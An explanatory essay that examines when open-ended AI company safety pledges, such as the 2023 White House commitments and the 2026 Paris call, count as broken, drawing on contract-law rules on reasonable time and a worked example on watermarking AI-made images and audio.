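# Open-ended AI safety pledges: when does a promise without a deadline or success criterion count as broken?

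## What an open-ended safety pledge is and the ways it can fail

An AI company makes an open-ended safety pledge when it publicly promises to act on the risks of its technology but leaves out a completion date, a measurable target, or both. In a typical example from July 2023, seven American companies agreed with the White House to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", including research on how to avoid bias and discrimination and protect privacy.

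Anyone checking that promise a year or five years later would lack most of what they need. The companies set no date by which the research had to begin or produce results. They did not specify an amount of money, staff or compute (the computing power used to train, run and study AI models), define a measure of success, or name a person or office responsible for the work. They also promised to prioritise the research without saying what it would take priority over. If a company doubled its research on bias while the rest of its research grew tenfold, its managers and critics could disagree about whether it had kept the promise even if they agreed on every figure.

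An explanatory paragraph under the promise broadens it without making it more specific. The paragraph commits the companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, protecting children and managing the risks of AI.

### The White House commitments of 2023

President Joe Biden's administration announced the commitments on 21 July 2023. The first signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Congress had not passed a general law on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and the administration presented the voluntary commitments as a step towards one.

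The companies made eight promises. The two on safety were to have their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. The two on security were to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to give outsiders incentives to find and report weaknesses. The four on trust were to build ways for users to tell when audio or visual content came from an AI system, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and develop advanced systems that help with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. Outsiders have since scored the companies on each promise.

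Two clauses at the top of the document affect any later judgement. Under the first, promises that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than those already on the market in mid-2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Under the second, the companies "intend" the promises to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

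So the commitments have an end, but no fixed date. The companies did not say whose regulations would count, or how much overlap is "substantially the same". A company could argue that a European or state law had released it from some of its promises, and a critic could reply that commitments agreed with the White House end only with a federal law. "Intend" is also weaker than "agree". Still, a promise meant to last until the law replaces it does not lapse because the public loses interest or the administration that obtained it leaves office.

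### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

Companies still make open-ended safety promises. On 9 November 2026, six weeks after several technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers that produced the Paris call. The French presidency released the text that evening (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), and the Dutch government posted it the next day with a list of signers (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

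Sources disagree about who signed. The Dutch list has nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. According to BetaKit, the declaration remains open to new endorsements, so late signatures may explain the extra governments, but they hardly explain the missing company. Anyone who wants to hold Sakana AI to the declaration must first establish that it signed.

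The signers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to accept responsibility according to their role, and to share information about incidents. The wording varies in strength. Developers firmly promise to put in place "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations" that they control, even while a model is still in training or used only inside the company. A weaker passage only recognises the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A promise of intermediate strength, much like the research promise of 2023, commits developers to "working on a clear governance structure" in which people know their duties, have enough resources and answer to independent overseers. A company that set up a committee the following week could truthfully say it was working on this, and could still say so in 2030. None of the developers' promises has a date,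 although the signers declared that "tangible and immediate results" were urgent.

A small change of verb in a press summary can change what a pledge promises. BetaKit reported that the firms had committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, but the developers promised only to have the means to do so and did not say when they would use it. Global News understated a promise when it reported that signers would work to develop a public repository of risk assessments. In the declaration, they agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format while "creating a publicly accessible shared repository". A signer that tried and failed to create the repository would have kept the promise as Global News reported it, but not as the declaration states it.

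The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are looser still. They grew out of a private meeting King Charles III held with AI leaders in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. Whether any of these companies has made a promise it could break depends on whether it signed the principles, not just on whether its people worked on them.

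Several of the ten AI principles that King Charles III and tech leaders unveiled could not be broken. One, for example, states the opinion that AI is an essential engine of human progress. Others are closer to promises. According to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, one is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", but it sets no deadline or test and doesn't say who must meet it. According to ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), the principle of caution at the frontier requires rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and another requires humans to stay responsible for decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or liberty. The testing principle could become a real pledge if a company adopted it and said who would do the testing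 and before what step.

*AI leaders get behind AI principles* (Gibson, 2026) quotes George Osborne, the head of OpenAI for Countries, who said at the launch that those who build AI have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Osborne publicly accepted a duty as an OpenAI executive, but he assigned it to the whole industry and included nothing measurable. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, told the same outlet that putting the principles into practice would require clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and the ability to step in when something goes wrong.

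### Why the wording stays open, and what it costs

Signers rarely explain why they left out a date, but some of the reasons are respectable. Nobody in July 2023 could say when a watermark for AI images would survive a determined effort to remove it, so a company that named a date would have been guessing. Fixed requirements also go out of date quickly in this field. The Paris signers wanted standards and evaluation tools that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", and a list of required tests written in November 2026 might have been obsolete within a year. The Dumfries principles were similarly meant to give people values and limits for judging choices that AI had not yet presented.

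Open wording also makes agreement easier. Each specific term gives some party a reason not to sign, and a government hosting a summit wants signatures by the end of the day. In the Paris promise on outside testing, for example, developers agree to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Companies that already give outsiders wide access and companies that give them very little can both sign this, since neither clearly has to change anything. Even so, Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. A stricter text might well have had fewer signatories, though there is no way to test this.

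The last reason is that a specific promise exposes a company to criticism. Journalists, investors and regulators can check whether a company kept a promise of 50 staff by June, but they can only argue about whether it kept a promise to prioritise something. Governments share some of this interest, because the host of a summit that produced dated promises will have to account for the missed ones. Some governments also regard a voluntary text as a step towards something firmer. The Associated Press reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee in the week of the Dumfries launch that he wanted a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

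Critics mostly attack the lack of enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement", but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". His complaint is fair, but vague wording is a separate problem. Missing a deadline can embarrass a company even if no regulator enforces it, because anyone can see that the date has passed. A regulator who had to enforce the promise of "working on a clear governance structure" would have as much trouble as anyone else deciding whether the company had kept it.

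Loose wording also hurts the companies that mean what they say. If a pledge is as consistent with spending almost nothing on safety research as with spending heavily, a company that spends heavily gets no credit for signing it. Readers learn little from the signature, and they may come to discount the better promises along with the poor ones.

### Three kinds of pledge and how each one fails

Much of the argument over whether a company broke its word comes from treating all promises alike, though a single document often contains three kinds. An effort pledge is a promise to work at something, whether or not the work succeeds. A result pledge is a promise to produce a particular thing. An event-triggered pledge is a promise that must be kept before some event.

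The promise to prioritise research on societal risks is an effort pledge. It fails if the company never starts the work, stops while the need remains, or makes only a token effort, such as a single researcher and an annual blog post at a company with thousands of engineers. It does not fail if the research finds nothing useful, just as a doctor who promised to treat a patient does not break her word if the patient fails to recover. Token effort is by far the hardest of these failures to prove, because the company can point to some work and the promise set no minimum. OpenAI's promise, also made in July 2023, to devote 20 percent of its computing power to a safety problem is another effort pledge, but it gives outsiders a figure to argue from.

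The White House promise of "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated" is a result pledge, so effort alone does not fulfil it. A company that spent three years and a great deal of money without producing a mechanism has not done what it promised. A company might also meet a result pledge in only a token way, by releasing a detector that recognises a small part of its own output, or a label that vanishes when someone crops the picture. The wording of the Paris repository pledge leaves room for this. The signers wrote that the repository "could" include testing protocols, benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests, so a nearly empty website would arguably match the words. A company can also fulfil a result pledge and later undo it by withdrawing the tool.

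Pledges tied to an event do better, because the event serves as a deadline. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including all seven of the original White House signers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments had organised the commitments. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, which carried the British government's announcement, gives the main terms. Each company would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models, and would define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless something reduces it. The thresholds were due before the next summit, which opened in France in February 2025. Any company that published its thresholds in March would have been late under any reading, though publishing them could still repair some of the harm.

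The Seoul deadline was easy to apply because it depended on a public event that the French government controlled. A deadline is harder to apply when it depends on an event inside the company. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, tiers that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, before it trained models that reached the third. A company that makes such a promise decides when to train and is the first to know when a model has reached the relevant level. Outsiders may not find out until months later, and the company may dispute that the event happened.

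The Seoul signers also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Developing or deploying a single such model would break this promise. But a company that never defined any thresholds would never reach a point at which it had to stop. Failing to keep one pledge can therefore make another ineffective without anyone visibly breaking it.

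Any of the three kinds can also end with the company disowning it. The company may announce a change of policy, drop the promise from a new version of a document, or tell a reporter that the promise no longer applies. A company that halts a project may intend to resume it later, but one that disowns a promise has told the public not to expect it to be kept. Silence falls somewhere between the two, and people who watch these companies spend a lot of effort trying to interpret it.

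### When not doing it becomes a breach

Nonperformance means that a company has not done what it promised. A breach also requires that the promised action was due and that the company had no excuse. Similarly, under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's 1981 summary of American contract law, failure to perform is a breach once performance is due. The distinction is useful for voluntary pledges too, though calling one breached does not imply that anyone could sue over it. On the morning after the Paris meeting, no fair person would have called a missing repository a breach. If it were still missing in 2036, most people would want to call it one, even though the text of the pledge would be the same. An account of breach has to explain when in those ten years the change came.

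There are three positions on when a company breaches an undated pledge, and they give different answers for the same facts. On the most literal reading, the company can never breach the pledge because it never agreed to a time. On the second view, it is in breach once a reasonable time has passed, which is the period contract law supplies when the parties named no date. On the third, it breaches only by abandonment, meaning words or conduct that show it no longer intends to perform.

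| What the company did | No date, no breach | Breach after a reasonable time | Breach only on abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never started | No breach | Breach once the time has run | No breach, unless its conduct shows it gave up |
| Made a token effort | No breach | Breach if the effort over that time falls short of what the promise required | No breach while it seriously means to continue |
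| Started, then stopped | No breach | Breach if it does not resume in time | Breach if it does not mean to resume |
| Let the event come first | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Disowned the promise | No breach, only a change of policy | Breach, probably at once | Breach |

The positions agree only where an event supplied the due date, and that is a strong practical argument for tying a promise to one.

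The argument that a pledge without a deadline cannot be breached rests on fairness to the company. If its negotiators refused a deadline, an outsider who reads one into the text is holding the company to terms it rejected. But the companies and governments, including the Biden administration when it announced pledges from seven companies, presented these promises as worth having. A promise that let a company do nothing would not be. The duration clause raises a second objection, because it is hard to see what the companies meant to keep "in effect" until regulation arrived if nothing they did in the meantime could count as a breach.

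A reasonable-time rule fits ordinary habits better. If a man borrows a ladder and promises to return it without saying when, people still expect him to return it within a reasonable time. But people know roughly how long it takes to return a ladder. Nobody has a comparable sense of how long it takes to learn to mark AI-made video reliably, or to find out whether a model might resist human control, so a judge who sets a deadline for such work may be guessing, just as the company would have been.

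The abandonment view does not require that guess. It relies on evidence that outsiders can often obtain, such as a public statement, a deleted page or a disbanded team. Its weakness is that it gives companies an incentive to stay quiet. Under this view, a company that announces it has dropped a promise breaks it that day, while a competitor that did no work and said nothing may never break its own.

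## Deciding when an undated promise is overdue

Judges often have to decide when an undated promise fell due, even when nobody could have predicted how long the work would take. They do not accept that a missing date lets the person who made the promise wait forever. MFMac's *My contract does not contain a completion date* explains that a builder whose contract has no completion date must still finish within a reasonable time, and that the customer can claim damages if the builder takes longer.

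### The reasonable-time rule

For sales of goods, American states have enacted the rule as section 2-309(1) of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on commercial dealings. If the parties agreed no time for delivery or "any other action under a contract", the time "shall be a reasonable time", as worded in the New York State Senate's *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination* (2014). In an official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version of the section, the drafters wrote that a reasonable time depends on what is acceptable commercial conduct, given the nature, purpose and circumstances of the action. They also wanted to avoid surprises, so a party who thinks the other has taken too long should normally give notice before treating the contract as broken.

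Section 204 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is broader. It covers contracts of every kind and any essential term the parties left out, including time. The court supplies "a term which is reasonable in the circumstances" (quoted in Speidel 1982, *Restatement Second*), but only if the parties made a bargain, meaning an agreement to exchange promises or performances, and made it definite enough to be a contract. Speidel complained that the drafters gave judges no method for choosing the missing term. Anyone who borrows the rule for AI pledges will also lack a method.

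English judges usually start from *Hick v Raymond & Reid*, a House of Lords decision from 1893. A ship brought grain to London, and a dockers' strike delayed the unloading. The bills of lading (shipping documents) set no date for the consignees, the firm receiving the cargo, to unload it. The shipowner argued that a reasonable time meant the time unloading would take in ordinary circumstances, and that the consignees should bear the cost of a strike because they had to provide the labour. The Lords held that the consignees were not liable to the shipowner, according to isurv's summary of the case.

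Lord Herschell disagreed in *Hick v Raymond and Reid*, saying there was "no such thing as a reasonable time in the abstract" because even ordinary conditions in a port change with the season and the weather. The court had to look at the actual circumstances, provided the consignees had not caused or contributed to the delay. Lord Watson added that a party meets its obligation despite a long delay if the causes were beyond its control and it acted neither negligently nor unreasonably.

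An AI company could rely on the same reasoning if its outside auditor went bankrupt halfway through an audit, but not if the company had moved the engineers helping the auditor onto a product launch.

### What courts weigh

In *Fink v 218 Hamilton*, excerpted by the New York Appellate Digest (2024), a New York appeal court listed the main factors for deciding when an undated promise is overdue. They include the nature and object of the contract, the parties' earlier conduct, their good faith and experience, and possible hardship to either of them. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction, *Time of Performance Where Contract Is Silent* (1971), also has jurors consider what the parties had in mind when they made the contract.

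In simple cases, the nature of the task largely determines how long is reasonable. According to Howard's *Open Terms Relating to Time in Contracts for the Sale of Goods* (1973), Canadian courts found ten days reasonable for a car that the dealer had to order in a particular colour, and four months for a piano that the seller had to build. In an example from the British government's notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, a builder who has not finished a 25-metre garden wall after six months is most likely late.

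Software projects are closer to AI safety work, and in 2003 an English judge had to decide whether one was late. In July 2000, Astea had agreed to install a program for the call centre of Time Group, a computer maker. The start date slipped from September to October and then to November. In March 2001, with the program still not running, Time suggested suspending the work and then refused to pay. Astea sued for payment, and Time replied that Astea had already broken the contract by taking too long.

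Judge Richard Seymour decided the point in hindsight, using what was known to have happened by 6 March 2001, the date by which Time said a reasonable period had run out. The factors quoted in *Astea (UK) Ltd v Time Group Ltd* include any estimate the supplier gave, whether the customer or third parties had to cooperate, and the exact cause of the delay. The judge found that Astea was not late. Pinsent Masons' *Astea (UK) Limited v Timegroup Limited* reports that Time's other new systems had problems, so it was not ready for part of the software until 30 October 2000, and that Astea's staff were willing and helpful during testing. Time had to prove the delay was unreasonable, but it called no expert on how long such work should take. It relied on Astea's original estimate and argued that Astea had assigned too few people to meet it.

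A critic of an AI company could easily make Time's mistake. A missed estimate is evidence of lateness, but the critic also needs an independent estimate of how long competent people would take, which competitors' progress can provide. If four companies have built something and a fifth of similar size has not, the fifth has to explain why.

The promisor lost in *Barkby v Cornerstone* (2022), although both sides had relied on *Hick*, as Conventus Law notes. Cornerstone had agreed to do work involving a mast for a property developer, with no agreed completion date. The court found that Cornerstone would have finished by the end of March 2020, as first envisaged, if poor ground conditions had not delayed it by five months. It finished on 7 August. HK Legal's *No time to lose* also describes delays that Cornerstone caused itself. Cornerstone let another site use a replacement mast it had ordered,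 allowed a contract for fibre to lapse, and did not give this contract enough priority among the 50 it had under way. The court held that it had taken longer than a reasonable time. Being busy with other work did not excuse the delay, and it would be an equally poor excuse for an AI company that had promised to "prioritize" something.

A delay can be so long that the exact due date doesn't matter. In 2017 a developer, Calibrex, agreed to buy three residential lots in Ontario, then failed to meet its obligations for almost five years. In 2024 the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a deadline imposed by a lower court, according to Gilbertson Davis' *Time is of the Essence*. Calibrex was already in breach when it tried to act in 2022, according to Law Times' *Ontario Court of Appeal upholds termination of real estate agreement*. It argued that the seller should first have given notice of a closing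 date. The judges said that notice is not always required, according to the text published by Canadian Lawyer. They contrasted the case with an older dispute about home renovations, in which the parties had no target date and it was only fair to give a warning.

These factors can give two promises in one document different due dates. The developers who signed the Paris call in November 2026 promised to set up mechanisms to shut down models they control. They can do that with little outside help, and the signers had declared immediate results urgent, so a year would seem more than enough time. The shared repository of risk findings requires governments and rival companies to agree on a format and find someone to run it. Two years without one would be disappointing but would not by itself show that a particular signer was late.

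### Demanding an assurance

Under section 2-609 of the UCC, a party to a sale who has reasonable grounds to doubt that the other side will perform may demand "adequate assurance of due performance" in writing. Until it receives that assurance, it may suspend its own performance if doing so is commercially reasonable. The New York State Senate's *Right to Adequate Assurance of Performance* gives the other party a reasonable time to answer, up to thirty days. If the demand was justified and no adequate assurance arrives in that time, the other party has repudiated the contract, meaning the law treats it as having refused to perform. According to Nolo's *What Is a Demand for Adequate Assurance Letter?*, the party making the demand may set a shorter deadline, but whether that deadline is reasonable depends on the circumstances.

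Under the drafters' comment on the section, also published by the D.C. Council, a reasonable ground for doubt need not come from the same contract. For example, a buyer who needs precision parts for immediate use may have grounds for doubt after learning that the seller has been delivering defective ones to other customers with similar needs. Whether an assurance is adequate depends partly on who gives it. A reputable seller can often just promise that a defect will not happen again, but a "known corner-cutter" may have to offer a guarantee. Repeated failures count cumulatively against a party, but someone who keeps demanding assurances needs more obvious grounds each time.

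Asking a promisor to perform carries little risk, as the North Carolina Court of Appeals' *Southern Utilities, Inc. v. Jerry Mandel Machinery Corporation* (1984) illustrates. A buyer had paid a $4,000 deposit on a $13,900 machine, with no date set for the balance. Four months later the seller wrote asking for the rest. The buyer replied that it lacked the spare capital and that the seller could return the deposit if the seller did not want to wait. After a second request, the buyer again asked for its deposit. In court it claimed that the seller had broken the contract by asking for payment. The judges held that the seller had only expressed a wish to go ahead, and that the buyer had repudiated the contract by refusing to pay.

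### Writing to an AI company

Journalists, legislators and researchers have no right to an answer under section 2-609, but they can follow much the same steps. For example, one of them could ask in late 2027 whether a Paris signatory has built its shut-down mechanisms.

1. Quote the promise exactly, with its date, and confirm that the company made it. The lists of Paris signers disagree about Sakana AI, so a letter to that company should begin by asking whether it signed.
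2. Give the grounds for concern as facts the company can correct. For example, it has published nothing on the subject in a year, or a rival has already described its own mechanism.
3. Ask what the company has finished, what remains and when it expects to be done. Request something an outsider can check, such as a technical description or the name of the person responsible. If the company gives an estimate, it has supplied one of the factors Judge Seymour considered.
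4. Propose a completion date, with reasons. Pinsent Masons advises customers of slow software suppliers to do this, explaining why the date is both necessary and reasonable.
5. Allow thirty days for a reply. Send a copy to the government that hosted the pledge, and one reminder before the time runs out.
6. Publish the letter and the full reply, or report that none came. Then check again on the proposed date.

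A legislator can follow up on an evasive reply at a public hearing. A researcher can send the same letter to every signer and compare the answers, which makes it harder for any company to claim it was singled out.

A company's silence toward a reporter does not mean what it would in contract law. The company has not repudiated its pledge by ignoring the reporter, because it owed no answer. Its lawyers may distrust all such letters, or its press office may have lost this one. The UCC's drafters also treated failure to reply to a proposed time limit as acceptance of it, but a reporter cannot do the same. The reporter can accurately write that the company did not object to a proposed date of June 2028, but not that it agreed. Still, a company that has kept its promise can usually prove it in a paragraph. If most signers do so and one ignores two letters, readers can reasonably have less confidence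 in that company.

Writing to the company early also helps. The drafters noted that when both parties to a sale let a reasonable time pass in silence, a court may conclude that they have extended it. An AI company could similarly say in 2030 that nobody had ever asked about its pledge. A dated letter in the public record would disprove that. The main weakness of counting only abandonment as a breach was that a company could benefit from staying quiet, and a letter makes that harder.

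### Pledges are not contracts

AI companies could object that none of these rules apply to them. Section 204 requires a bargain, and section 2-609 applies only to contracts of sale. In most cases, a public pledge is made to nobody in particular and without payment, and no court will decide whether the company kept it.

Without a counterparty, the facts are harder to establish. Time Group worked alongside Astea and knew many of the reasons for the delay, whereas a journalist usually knows only what an AI company publishes. It is also unclear whose expectations should count. The administration that negotiated the 2023 White House commitments would be the natural choice, but it is no longer in office.

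A company could complain that reading strict deadlines into an unpaid, voluntary pledge unfairly punishes those who volunteered, while a rival that promised nothing escapes criticism. Companies might respond by promising less, which is a real drawback. But the companies did get public credit for signing, and they can't reasonably keep that credit while denying that they promised anything.

The lack of a court matters most because a critic who declares a pledge overdue is both accuser and judge, often with little evidence. A court would hear both sides, order them to produce documents and have no stake in the result. A fair critic sets out each factor, publishes the company's explanation and claims no more certainty than the evidence allows.

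The way judges interpret a promise does carry over. The *Restatement*, as quoted by Speidel, defines a promise as a show of intention that justifies the other person "in understanding that a commitment has been made". The definition doesn't require payment, which only helps decide whether a court will enforce the promise. A company that announces a safety pledge beside a president has every reason to know that people will take it as a commitment to act within some useful period. That is enough to call the company late if it doesn't, whether or not anyone could sue it.

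### Counting by risk or by difficulty

For the car, the piano and the wall, a reasonable time was based on how long the work takes. For AI safety, that method can set a deadline too late to prevent the harm. If a reliable safeguard takes five years to develop and the models that need it arrive in two, a company could meet the deadline three years after the safeguard was needed.

Courts sometimes judge a reasonable time by when performance is needed. Howard cites fruit, which rots, and fashionable clothes, which lose their use when the season ends. If a seller knows that the buyer must finish a job for someone else by a certain date, a reasonable time is one that lets the buyer meet that date. A safeguard for a dangerous model likewise has little value after the danger has arrived. The company also sets much of the timetable. Under *Hick*, it could not excuse a delay that it caused, and a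 company that speeds up model development while keeping its safeguards on the old schedule has arguably caused the safeguards to fall behind.

The case against is that urgency does not make research easier, and a company that works hard on an unsolved problem is not negligent because the problem has become more pressing. People also disagree widely about the risk. Depending on whether they expect a catastrophe next year or none at all, they could call every pledge overdue today or never call one overdue. Howard's seller at least knew of the buyer's deadline, and jurors in New Jersey must look for the time the parties intended. Holding a company to a critic's private forecast would be unfair, and the pressure might only produce a token safeguard sooner.

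A company that promised a safeguard for a type of model can hold the model back until the safeguard is ready, however hard the research proves. It is therefore fair to base the due date on risk and set it at the moment when the model could first do the harm. The estimate of risk should come from the company's own published statements where possible, since it cannot easily object to a deadline based on its own warnings. General research on bias or privacy has no such moment, so outsiders have to judge whether it is late by the difficulty of the work and the company's diligence.

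## Worked example: the promise to build tools that mark AI-made content

Fake AI images were already causing harm when seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 to help people recognise them. The companies did not promise to hold back any model until a marking tool was ready, so the fair way to judge whether one was late is to consider how hard the work was and how quickly its competitors did it. This comparison is easier than usual because several large companies made the same promise on the same day.

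### The wording and its gaps

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to "develop and deploy mechanisms" that would let users "understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated". The mechanisms were to include "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". The companies also agreed to build tools for checking whether content came from their own systems. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user.

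The promise does not cover text. A US official told reporters that it "applies to audio and visual content", according to The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023). Some of the press missed this, including Silicon UK's *AI Firms Agree Safeguards, Including Watermarks For AI Content*, which listed text among the things the companies would watermark. The White House also used looser language elsewhere. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a version in which users would know "when content is AI generated".

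The companies also left out content that people can easily tell from reality, and content designed to be recognisable as the company's own, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. The promises covered only models more powerful than a baseline, which for images was OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the eight companies that joined that September each used their own best model as the baseline instead.

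The oddest limit is that a company had to mark only the output of public systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". Read alone, this would exempt a company that never developed a watermark from marking anything, much as a company without risk thresholds could never cross one under the Seoul commitments. But the companies separately promised to develop the mechanisms, and that promise can become overdue.

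### How the marks work and how they get lost

Companies mainly use two methods. One is signed metadata, which follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When an AI tool makes an image, it attaches a record of the image's origin and any edits, and signs it cryptographically. Software can then check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since. In an example from OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, the check returns the issuer, the model and the time of creation.

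The record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and format changes can remove it. On 12 May 2026 mvidmar (2026), a Substack writer, made a picture of a polar bear with ChatGPT and reported removing its C2PA mark in three clicks.

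The other method, a statistical watermark, changes the content itself. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, explains how Google DeepMind's SynthID does this for images. One neural network, the encoder, slightly alters the pixels of a finished picture in a pattern that people cannot see. A second network, the decoder, gives a score for whether the pattern is present and can often recover a short hidden message about the source.

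If the score required for a detection is set too low, the tool will flag real photographs as AI-made. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a system that scanned a billion unmarked images would wrongly flag ten million of them. DeepMind tested the version it offers to partners at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, using 30 kinds of edit such as cropping, compression and added noise. Under the worst of these edits, taken together, the tool found the mark in 99.72 percent of marked images, compared with 83.37 percent for the next best method.

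Those are the developer's own figures. In March 2026 Alosh Denny, who works independently of Google, published an analysis of about 123,000 images from Google's Gemini. Denny claimed that the watermark contains a fixed pattern and that he had disrupted most of it without visibly damaging the pictures. The same knowledge would let a forger add the watermark to a real photograph. According to PPC Land, nobody has independently replicated the result and Google has not responded to it.

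None of these tests measures how many marks survive on social networks, where most people would encounter a fake. Even if a mark survives an upload, it helps viewers only if the platform reads it and shows a label. YouTube does this automatically for SynthID and C2PA, and uploaders cannot change the label. For a broader figure, mvidmar cites second-hand an analysis of 50 widely used AI systems, which found that 38 percent marked their output adequately and 8 percent had specific labels for deepfakes. This is useful evidence about the market, but weak evidence about whether companies kept the White House promise, since many of those systems may belong to companies that never signed it.

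### What the companies released

Google and OpenAI have left the clearest public record.

| Date | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2023 | Google launches SynthID for images, for a limited set of customers | PPC Land |
| 2024 | OpenAI starts adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google extends SynthID to video and text | PPC Land |
| May 2025 | Google announces a detection portal, with a waitlist | PPC Land |
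| December 2025 | Google adds video checks to its Gemini app | PPC Land |
| 19 May 2026 | OpenAI adds SynthID to images and opens an image checker to the public | OpenAI |
| 31 July 2026 | OpenAI adds SynthID to supported audio and extends the checker to it | OpenAI |

Google released a watermarking tool quickly, but at first only as a test version for some of its cloud customers, as *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) describes. Those customers could choose whether to add the watermark, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind has launched a watermarking tool for AI-generated images* (2023). An optional watermark does little to stop forgery, because a forger can leave it off. By May 2025, the tool also covered audio, and Google had marked more than 10 billion items, as Google's *SynthID Detector* reports. A year later, Google had marked more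 than 100 billion images and videos.

OpenAI relied mainly on metadata to mark its images until May 2026, when it adopted a competitor's watermark. Before then, it had put visible watermarks on Sora videos and an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool, and in 2024 it had given researchers an early image detector.

Meta is harder to judge. According to mvidmar, it developed watermarks called Stable Signature, for images, and AudioSeal, for audio. InfoQ (2026) lists Meta among the companies applying C2PA metadata by August 2026. But the promise was to deploy such tools as well as develop them, so a verdict would require the dates on which Meta began marking the output of its public products.

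The promise required very little of Anthropic, whose Claude models mainly write text. Apple signed in July 2024 and had models that produced audio and images, yet Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that it was marking their output by the end of that year. Five months was too short to call Apple late, so anyone judging it now should first check what it has done since.

It is also uncertain how much of this work the promise caused. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) noted progress on watermarks but said the companies might have made that progress anyway. This uncertainty weakens the case for voluntary pledges as policy, but it does not affect whether a company broke its promise, because a company keeps a result pledge by producing the result, whatever its motive.

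### The text watermark OpenAI held back

In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but had not released it. A text watermark uses a secret key to slightly shift the model's choice of words, leaving a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector with the same key can find.

The tool had been ready for about a year, and one insider said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that internal documents described it as "99.9% effective". That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the passages and the rate of false alarms.

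In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal article quoted by Willison (2024). But in a company survey of ChatGPT users, almost 30 percent said they would use the service less if OpenAI watermarked its text.

OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it said its teams had put audiovisual marking first. It said the text watermark still worked well when small parts of a text were paraphrased, but people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) reports another worry about the effect on non-native English speakers.

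This was not a plain breach, because OpenAI had never promised to mark text. The phrase "audio or visual" appears repeatedly in the detailed document, and the official who explained it to reporters described the same limit. A critic could still argue that the looser White House wording gave the public reason to expect more, but if the public was misled, the White House's summary is more to blame than OpenAI.

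If the promise had covered text, OpenAI would have struggled to defend itself. It had promised to deploy as well as develop, and holding back a tool for fear of losing users is a company's own choice. Its technical objection was stronger, because the promise called for "robust" marking. Google used a text watermark in Gemini, and across nearly 20 million responses users rated marked and unmarked text about equally. But research published in August 2025 found that paraphrasing and back-translation substantially weakened Google's watermark, a problem OpenAI had also reported with its own.

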